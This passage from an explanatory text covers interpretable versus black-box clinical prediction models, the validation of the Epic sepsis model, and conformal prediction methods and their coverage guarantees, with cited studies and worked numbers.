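A doctor can look at each curve and object to it. Caruana (2022) reports that such a model also linked chest pain, heart disease and obstructed airways to a lower risk of death, and that jumps in the curves at round numbers almost always came from human decisions or policies. The curve for age went wrong above 100, so Caruana constrained it to move in only one direction, like the prior that made a beam's failure risk rise with the load. Caruana adds that the unrepaired model is right for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the care they get. The model needs repair only if doctors use it to choose care.

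After deleting the asthma effect, someone would still have to estimate how much asthma raises the risk without intensive care, which makes this a case for expert elicitation.

### Understand the model or test it?

Many companies keep a black-box model and add a second, simpler model to explain its decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this perpetuates bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm, and that designers should instead build models that people can understand. An explanation that matches the black box for 95% of patients is wrong about the other 5%, and a doctor can't tell which ones.

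Understandable models may be less accurate, as the rule-based model was compared with the neural network in the pneumonia project. But according to a University of Pittsburgh abstract of a talk by Caruana, generalised additive models are often as accurate as complex ones, and they gave state-of-the-art accuracy on pneumonia. They are more likely to match complex models on patient records, where each column already means something, than on images, where a doctor could learn nothing from a curve for a single pixel. Rudin thinks that interpretable models are possible in computer vision too.

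A transparent model also helps only if someone recognises a bad pattern. Every doctor knows that asthma is dangerous, but a misleading curve for an obscure blood test could easily go unnoticed. Another reply is that doctors already prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. On this view, a black box needs thorough testing where doctors will use it.

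The Epic Sepsis Model shows what can happen without such testing. This proprietary model runs inside hospitals' electronic records and warns staff which patients are at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals could not inspect how it worked, and they commonly introduce such tools without first checking them on their own patients. When researchers tested it, its area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

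Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. This is a clear improvement, but performance still varied a lot between institutions. The study also reports a low positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct), so most alerts were probably false. This can happen even with a high area under the curve when a condition is uncommon. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 15% of other patients, which corresponds to an area of roughly 0.9. If 5% of patients develop sepsis, about 78% of its alerts are false. The study advises each hospital to validate the model locally and limit the number of alerts.

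Local validation would have caught the weaknesses of the first sepsis model, but not the flaw in the pneumonia model. In a hospital that sends asthmatics straight to intensive care, they rarely die, so the model's predictions would match the records. Finding the flaw required someone who knew why these patients survived to look at what the model had learned.

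## Which non-Bayesian methods give guarantees, and what do they assume?

A hospital can test a black-box model on its own patients and use conformal prediction to turn the model's errors into a range around each new prediction. The method guarantees how often those ranges will contain the true outcome, and it needs neither a prior nor knowledge of how the model works. It does need assumptions, which are easiest to see in an older method, the exact interval for a proportion.

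### Exact intervals

When 12 of 20 patients responded to a drug, the exact 95% interval for the response rate ran from 36% to 81%, using the method Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. These are the limits because 12 or more patients would respond only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 36%, and 12 or fewer would respond only 2.5% of the time if it were 81%. The rule of three for a record with no failures is nearly the same calculation, but it puts the whole 5% at one end.

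The interval's coverage is usually above 95% because the number of responders must be a whole number. With 20 patients, coverage is 95.9% if the true response rate is 50% and 98.9% if it is 10%. An exact test, such as the standard test on 40 children, uses the same binomial probabilities to limit false positives. Both methods assume that patients respond independently and with the same probability. The guarantee would fail if patients were clustered in four clinics, which also made the Bayesian posterior too narrow.

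### Turning errors into ranges

Suppose a hospital buys a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay. Staff run it on 99 recent patients who were not in its training data and record the size of each error. The 90th smallest error is, say, 4 days. If the model predicts 7 days for the next patient, the hospital reports a range of 3 to 11 days. This procedure has at least a 90% chance of covering the next patient's stay.

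In general, the analyst chooses a score s(x, y) that is higher when the outcome y fits the model's prediction for case x less well. With n held-out cases and an allowed miss rate α, the cut-off is the score with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The prediction set contains every outcome whose score is no higher than the cut-off. With 99 cases and α = 0.10, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

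The same procedure works for diagnoses if each one's score is one minus the probability the model gives it. With a cut-off of 0.85, the set would contain every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A large set can mean that the model is uncertain, but sets can also be larger than they should be. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared such sets with the labels that several experts gave to the same cell images. The sets reliably included the true class but often also included unlikely ones.

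### Why at least 90%?

The proof needs only exchangeability. Put the new patient's score together with the 99 old ones. If the order of the 100 patients carries no information, the new score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The range covers the new patient whenever the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the old ones, which happens when it ranks 90th or lower among all 100. Therefore

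$$\Pr(\text{covered}) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{90}{100}$$

Because k is rounded up, this is never less than 1 − α. Ties between scores can only raise it.

The argument doesn't require the model to be accurate. A model that guessed at random would also get 90% coverage, but its ranges would be too wide to be useful. The guarantee fails if the model was trained on the 99 patients, because its errors on them would then be smaller than its errors on new patients.

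When data are scarce, holding patients back can leave too few to fit the model well. Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, contrast this version, split conformal prediction, with the original, full version. Full conformal prediction takes each possible outcome for the new patient, adds it to the data, refits the model to everyone, and keeps the outcome if its score is not among the worst 10%. It uses every patient both to fit the model and to calibrate the range, and it often gives narrower ranges, but it may need a hundred refits for a single prediction.

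### Limiting a loss

Some errors are matters of degree. A model that outlines polyps on images of the gut can miss a tenth of a polyp or all of it. Conformal risk control puts a limit on the expected loss, here the share of the polyp that the model misses. Let λ be a setting that makes the model more cautious as it rises, for example by marking more of the image as suspicious. If Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on held-out case i and B is the largest possible loss, the analyst chooses

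$$\hat\lambda = \min\left\{\lambda : \frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}$$

The extra B stands for an imaginary patient with the worst possible result. With 99 cases, B = 1 and α = 0.10, the observed losses can total at most 9. If each loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule allows 9 misses, which again gives the 90th smallest score.

If the analyst could also see the next patient's losses, they could choose the least cautious setting that kept the average over all 100 patients at or below 10%. Since the patients are exchangeable, the next patient's expected loss at that setting would be at most 10%. The actual rule uses the imaginary patient's loss instead, which is at least as large as the real one's, so it picks a setting at least as cautious. More caution never increases the share missed, so the 10% bound still holds.

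*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) calibrated a polyp model on 1,000 images, aiming for it to miss an average of 10% of a polyp, and tested it on 781 others. Over 1,000 random splits of the images, the average miss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. But an average of 10% could mean that the model misses a tenth of every polyp or that it misses one polyp in ten completely. A doctor who cares about completely missed polyps should choose a loss that counts them.

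The limit on misses also doesn't restrict false alarms, because a model that marks the whole image misses nothing. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) compared three versions of a polyp model, all of which met their targets for missed tissue. The version whose training accounted for those targets cut the false positive rate by 23% to 42% on average.

The original proof of conformal risk control also requires a loss that never increases as the model becomes more cautious. The share of marked tissue that is healthy doesn't meet this requirement, because it can rise or fall as the model marks more tissue. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantees to such losses and to models with several settings.

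### Groups that the average hides

The 90% coverage is an average over all patients. A group that makes up a tenth of them could in principle have zero coverage if everyone else had 100%. A group that makes up half of them would have at least 80%.

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups among people with or at risk of Alzheimer's disease. Their models forecast brain-scan measurements and memory scores one, two and four years after a first visit, and a forecast counted as correct only if its ranges contained every measurement. In each of two cohorts, they chose the groups to check before looking at the coverage. The table shows some results from the smaller cohort, which had 400 people, for a coverage target of 90%.

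| Group | Visits tested | One cut-off for everyone | A separate cut-off for each group | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 277 | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| Diagnosed with Alzheimer's | 55 | 89.1% | 70.9% | 90.9% |
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
| Severe score on a dementia scale | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |

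A single cut-off fails for the sickest patients because their course is harder to predict, so their errors are larger. More data from the whole population would not help. A separate cut-off for each group does even worse when the group is small. If a group has only four calibration cases, even a cut-off at their largest score covers a new case just 4/5 of the time. Zhong and colleagues used separate cut-offs with scores pooled from several splits of the data, and they set a floor based on the cut-off for everyone. This brought nearly all the groups up to the target, but the ranges for patients with severe scores were about twice as wide as the population-wide ranges.

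The individual figures are rough. For example, 82.5% coverage means 33 of 40 visits, and 36 would have met the target. The overall pattern is more convincing. With a single cut-off, the groups at high genetic or clinical risk fell short by 6.1 percentage points on average (95% interval 3.3 to 8.9). Groups defined by sex, age, education or race had no shortfall on average, but there were some gaps among them, such as a shortfall of about 5 points for the over-80s.

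Zhong and colleagues also report under-coverage in 57 of the 68 combinations of group, model and target they checked. In their summary, they attribute all 57 to the single cut-off, but their detailed results show that the count must include failures of the separate cut-offs. For example, with a 95% target in the smaller cohort, the single cut-off fell more than a percentage point short in one of nine groups, while the separate cut-offs did so in all nine.

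Coverage can also be too low for groups defined by the outcome. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports a test on chest images in which coverage was 90.0% overall but 84.2% for one of the two classes and 92.0% for the other. In the extreme case, if 5% of patients have a disease, a model that answers "healthy" for everyone has 95% coverage and misses every sick patient. Calibrating separately on sick and healthy patients prevents this if there are enough of each.

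### How many cases a small miss rate needs

If the rank k is larger than n, there is no score to use as the cut-off, and only a range that includes every possible outcome has the guarantee. A finite range therefore needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases, which is 19 for 95% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. Like the zero-failure bounds, conformal prediction needs many cases to support a claim about rare errors. A hospital that wants 99% coverage in each of ten patient groups needs at least 99 calibration cases from each group.

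Dividing patients into smaller and smaller groups can't give each patient a personal guarantee. Zhong and colleagues cite proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for every kind of patient without further assumptions, so a doctor still has to judge which patients are alike.

### New places, new cameras

Exchangeability fails when new cases come from a different source than the earlier ones. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier mainly on images taken through dermatoscopes, which are magnifying instruments for examining skin, and tested it on smartphone photographs. Its macro-F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights every class equally, fell from 74% to 55%. Its conformal prediction sets also narrowed down the diagnosis less well.

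*A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied four conformal methods to a classifier that sorts pancreatic tumours into two molecular subtypes. On patients from a different cohort, the best method reached 85.3% coverage against a 95% target. One of the four corrected for differences between the cohorts and did no better. Almost every prediction set contained exactly one subtype, so coverage was close to the classifier's accuracy. To reach 95%, the sets would have had to list both subtypes more often. All four methods met an 80% target.

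The best protection is to calibrate on cases from the place where the model will be used. The model can be trained anywhere, because the guarantee requires only that the calibration cases and the new ones be exchangeable. A clinic that uses smartphones could collect 99 photographs with confirmed diagnoses and recompute the cut-off to restore 90% coverage, though the lists of diagnoses would probably be longer. It would have to repeat this whenever the camera or the mix of patients changed.

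### What a prediction range leaves out

A conformal range is where the next outcome will probably fall if conditions stay the same. For the pneumonia model, the ranges would have covered the outcomes of 90% of patients under the usual care, a group that included the asthmatics who went straight to intensive care. They would not have shown what would happen to an asthmatic whom the hospital sent home.

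A prediction range also differs from an interval for an average effect. Suppose patients' blood pressure falls by 5 points on average on a drug, and the changes vary between patients with a standard deviation of 10. After 400 patients, investigators know the average to within about 1 point. A 90% range for the next patient still runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 11, and testing more patients would not narrow it much. A regulator deciding whether the drug works needs the interval for the average effect.

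Researchers have adapted conformal ideas to unknown quantities other than future observations. Aditi and Becker (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Quantum Fidelity Estimation*, put ranges around estimates of how closely a quantum device reaches its intended state. A standard conformal range would be right on average over many states, but an experimenter has only one. They therefore divide the possible results into bins and calibrate in each bin, which comes closer to a confidence interval.

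*Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models* (Carzon, Masserano and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that aims for correct coverage at every possible value of the unknown quantity. In one example, a neural network trained on an unrepresentative sample estimated the properties of stars. For large regions of possible values, its Bayesian sets had almost no chance of containing the truth. Recalibrating the sets on a separate group of stars brought coverage close to 90% everywhere. For this to work, the calibration stars must have known properties and produce their light by the same physical process as the stars under study.

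### A prior that changes only the width

Any score gives a valid range, so an analyst can take the score from a Bayesian model and keep the non-Bayesian guarantee. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (Fong and Holmes, 2021) scores each outcome by its posterior predictive density, which measures how plausible the outcome is under the model, given the data. It uses the full conformal version but avoids the refits by drawing thousands of random samples from the posterior once and reweighting them for each possible outcome for the new patient.

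The test used data from 442 diabetes patients to predict, from ten measurements, how far the disease had progressed. The target coverage was 80%. One prior for the noise in the outcomes was reasonable, and the other strongly favored values near zero. Interval widths are in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Prior for the noise | Bayesian interval: coverage | Bayesian interval: width | Conformal Bayes: coverage | Conformal Bayes: width |
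|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 80.6% | 1.84 | 80.8% | 1.87 |
| Far too small | 56.3% | 1.14 | 80.9% | 1.87 |

The bad prior made the Bayesian intervals much too narrow but left the conformal ones unchanged. Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection*, repeated the test on the same data with a smaller training set. Bayesian coverage fell to 49.2%, while the coverage of the conformal methods stayed between 79% and 81%.

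This prior did little harm to the conformal intervals because it was wrong about the size of the errors, not about the predictions. Conformal Bayes uses only the ranking of the scores, and a model that underestimates the noise still ranks outcomes by their distance from its prediction, so the ranking hardly changes. The prior did not help much either, probably because the data from about 300 training patients already supplied most of the information a prior could have added. A conformal method with no prior, built on an ordinary regression, gave a width of 1.86.

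The guarantee can also hold within each group. Fong and Holmes simulated five groups of ten cases with very different amounts of noise, then fitted a hierarchical model that wrongly assumed equal noise in every group. The Bayesian intervals had acceptable overall coverage (83%), but coverage was 52% in the noisiest group and 100% in the quietest. Conformal Bayes had coverage between 79% and 84% in every group. Its intervals were twice as wide as the Bayesian ones in the noisiest group and two-thirds narrower in the quietest.

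Doctors do not always want exact coverage. In a breast cancer data set, the Bayesian model's sets contained the right diagnosis 99% of the time and usually contained only one diagnosis. Conformal Bayes brought coverage down to the 80% target, partly by returning empty sets for some patients. Fong and Holmes suggest reporting both Bayesian and conformal intervals, since a large difference between them is a warning that the model is wrong. In the diabetes test with the bad prior, the widths of 1.14 and 1.87 would have given that warning.

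### What a good prior gains and a bad one costs

Peter Hoff's *Bayes-optimal prediction with frequentist coverage control* (2021) proves that, for many common models, the Bayesian score gives the smallest average range of any method with the same guaranteed coverage. The average is taken over the prior, so this advantage depends on the prior describing reality, and the ranges can become very wide if it doesn't.

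Suppose a model guesses people's ages from photographs, and its guesses for older faces are all 9 to 11 years too low. An analyst whose prior is that the model is right on average scores each face by its distance from the guess, so the range must extend 11 years in both directions, a width of 22 years. An analyst who first adds the average error of 10 years to each guess needs only 1 year in both directions, a width of 2 years. Both ranges are valid, but the first is too wide to be useful.

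Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron (2026), in *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction*, try to get the benefit of a good prior without this cost. They put a prior only on the model's average error, centred on zero, and score each case by how far its error r lies from a compromise value:

$$s = |\,r - a\,\bar r\,|, \qquad a = \frac{v^2}{v^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

Here r̄ is the average error on the n calibration cases, σ is the standard deviation of the individual errors and v is the prior's standard deviation for the average error. The analyst leaves the model almost unchanged when a is near 0 and corrects for almost the whole average error when a is near 1. An ordinary prior fixes the value of a in advance. The robust version has much heavier tails, so a moves towards 1 when the average error is large. The prior's influence therefore shrinks when it conflicts with the data, much as it does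 with the robust mixture prior.

A model trained on faces aged 18 to 50 was then calibrated and tested either on similar faces or on people over 50. The table shows the average widths of the 90% ranges. These widths are useful only for comparison with each other.

| Method | Similar faces, 10 calibration cases | Similar faces, 50 cases | Over-50s, 10 cases | Over-50s, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
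| Trust the model as it stands | 3.39 | 3.14 | 7.86 | 7.72 |
| Correct for the average error, no prior | 3.63 | 3.15 | 2.92 | 2.46 |
| Ordinary prior centred on zero error | 3.45 | 3.14 | 5.02 | 4.68 |
| Robust prior | 3.44 | 3.14 | 2.86 | 2.45 |

When the prior was right, it narrowed the ranges by about 5% with 10 calibration cases and by almost nothing with 50. When it was wrong, the ordinary prior widened them by 72% with 10 cases and 90% with 50. The robust prior kept the small gain and avoided the widening. All the ranges kept their coverage guarantee on the over-50s because the calibration cases were also over 50. The robust prior protects against an out-of-date model, but it doesn't help if the calibration cases are out of date too.

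An analyst who can't choose between several Bayesian models can average their scores. Bhagwat, Jiang and Kong (*CBMA*, 2025) weight each model by its posterior probability and prove that the averaged score keeps the full guarantee. With enough data, the ranges become as narrow as possible if one of the models is true. Merging each model's range by majority vote is simpler, but it can double the guaranteed miss rate, from 10% to 20%.

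A Bayesian model can also improve the shape of a prediction set. If a patient will probably either recover within days or stay in hospital for months, a single range has to include all the unlikely lengths of stay in between. Wu and colleagues let the set split into separate pieces, which cut its average size from 4.82 to 2.07 in a simulation with two clusters of outcomes.

### Conformal prediction as a Bayesian calculation

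A hospital calibrates a model once and may use the cut-off for years. It wants to know whether its own cut-off is good, but the 90% guarantee is an average over all the sets of 99 patients it could have drawn. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) shows how to get closer to a guarantee for the hospital's own cut-off. The method starts with a prior over the unknown distribution of the model's losses.

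The n observed losses, sorted from smallest to largest, divide future cases into n + 1 slices. Nobody knows what share of future cases will fall in each slice, but for independent cases the probability distribution of the shares U₁, …, Uₙ₊₁ is the same whatever the losses look like. It is a Dirichlet distribution that treats all the slices alike. Within each slice, Snell and Griffiths assume the worst loss possible there, which removes the need to choose a particular prior. The expected loss is then at most

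$$L^{+} = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} U_i\,\ell_{(i)}, \qquad \ell_{(n+1)} = B$$

where ℓ₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest loss. The mean of L⁺ is the sum of the observed losses plus B, divided by n + 1, which is exactly the quantity that conformal risk control keeps below α. The standard methods therefore use only the mean of this distribution and ignore its spread.

True coverage can vary widely. With 99 calibration patients and the 90th smallest error as the cut-off, it follows a Beta(90,10) distribution. Its mean is 90%, but there is a 46% chance that it is below 90% and a 6% chance that it is below 85%. A hospital that wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage would need to use the 95th smallest error.

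Snell and Griffiths tested this stricter rule, which asks for 95% confidence that the expected loss is within the target. The task was labelling the objects in photographs, with 1,000 calibration images. Over 10,000 random splits, conformal risk control exceeded its target in 43.8% and the stricter rule in 5.1%. The stricter rule increased the average set only slightly, from 2.93 labels to 3.04. An older non-Bayesian method with the same aim never exceeded the target, but its sets averaged 3.57 labels.

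The stricter rule becomes more cautious with very few calibration cases. In a simulation with 10 calibration cases and a target loss of 40%, conformal risk control exceeded the target in 20.9% of trials (exact interval 20.1% to 21.7%). The stricter rule exceeded it in only 0.1%, although it allowed 5%, and its average loss was 18%, compared with 34% for conformal risk control. It was much more cautious than necessary because its guarantee has to hold for every prior. Snell and Griffiths suggest that a specific prior could make it less cautious, but the guarantee would then depend on that prior being right.
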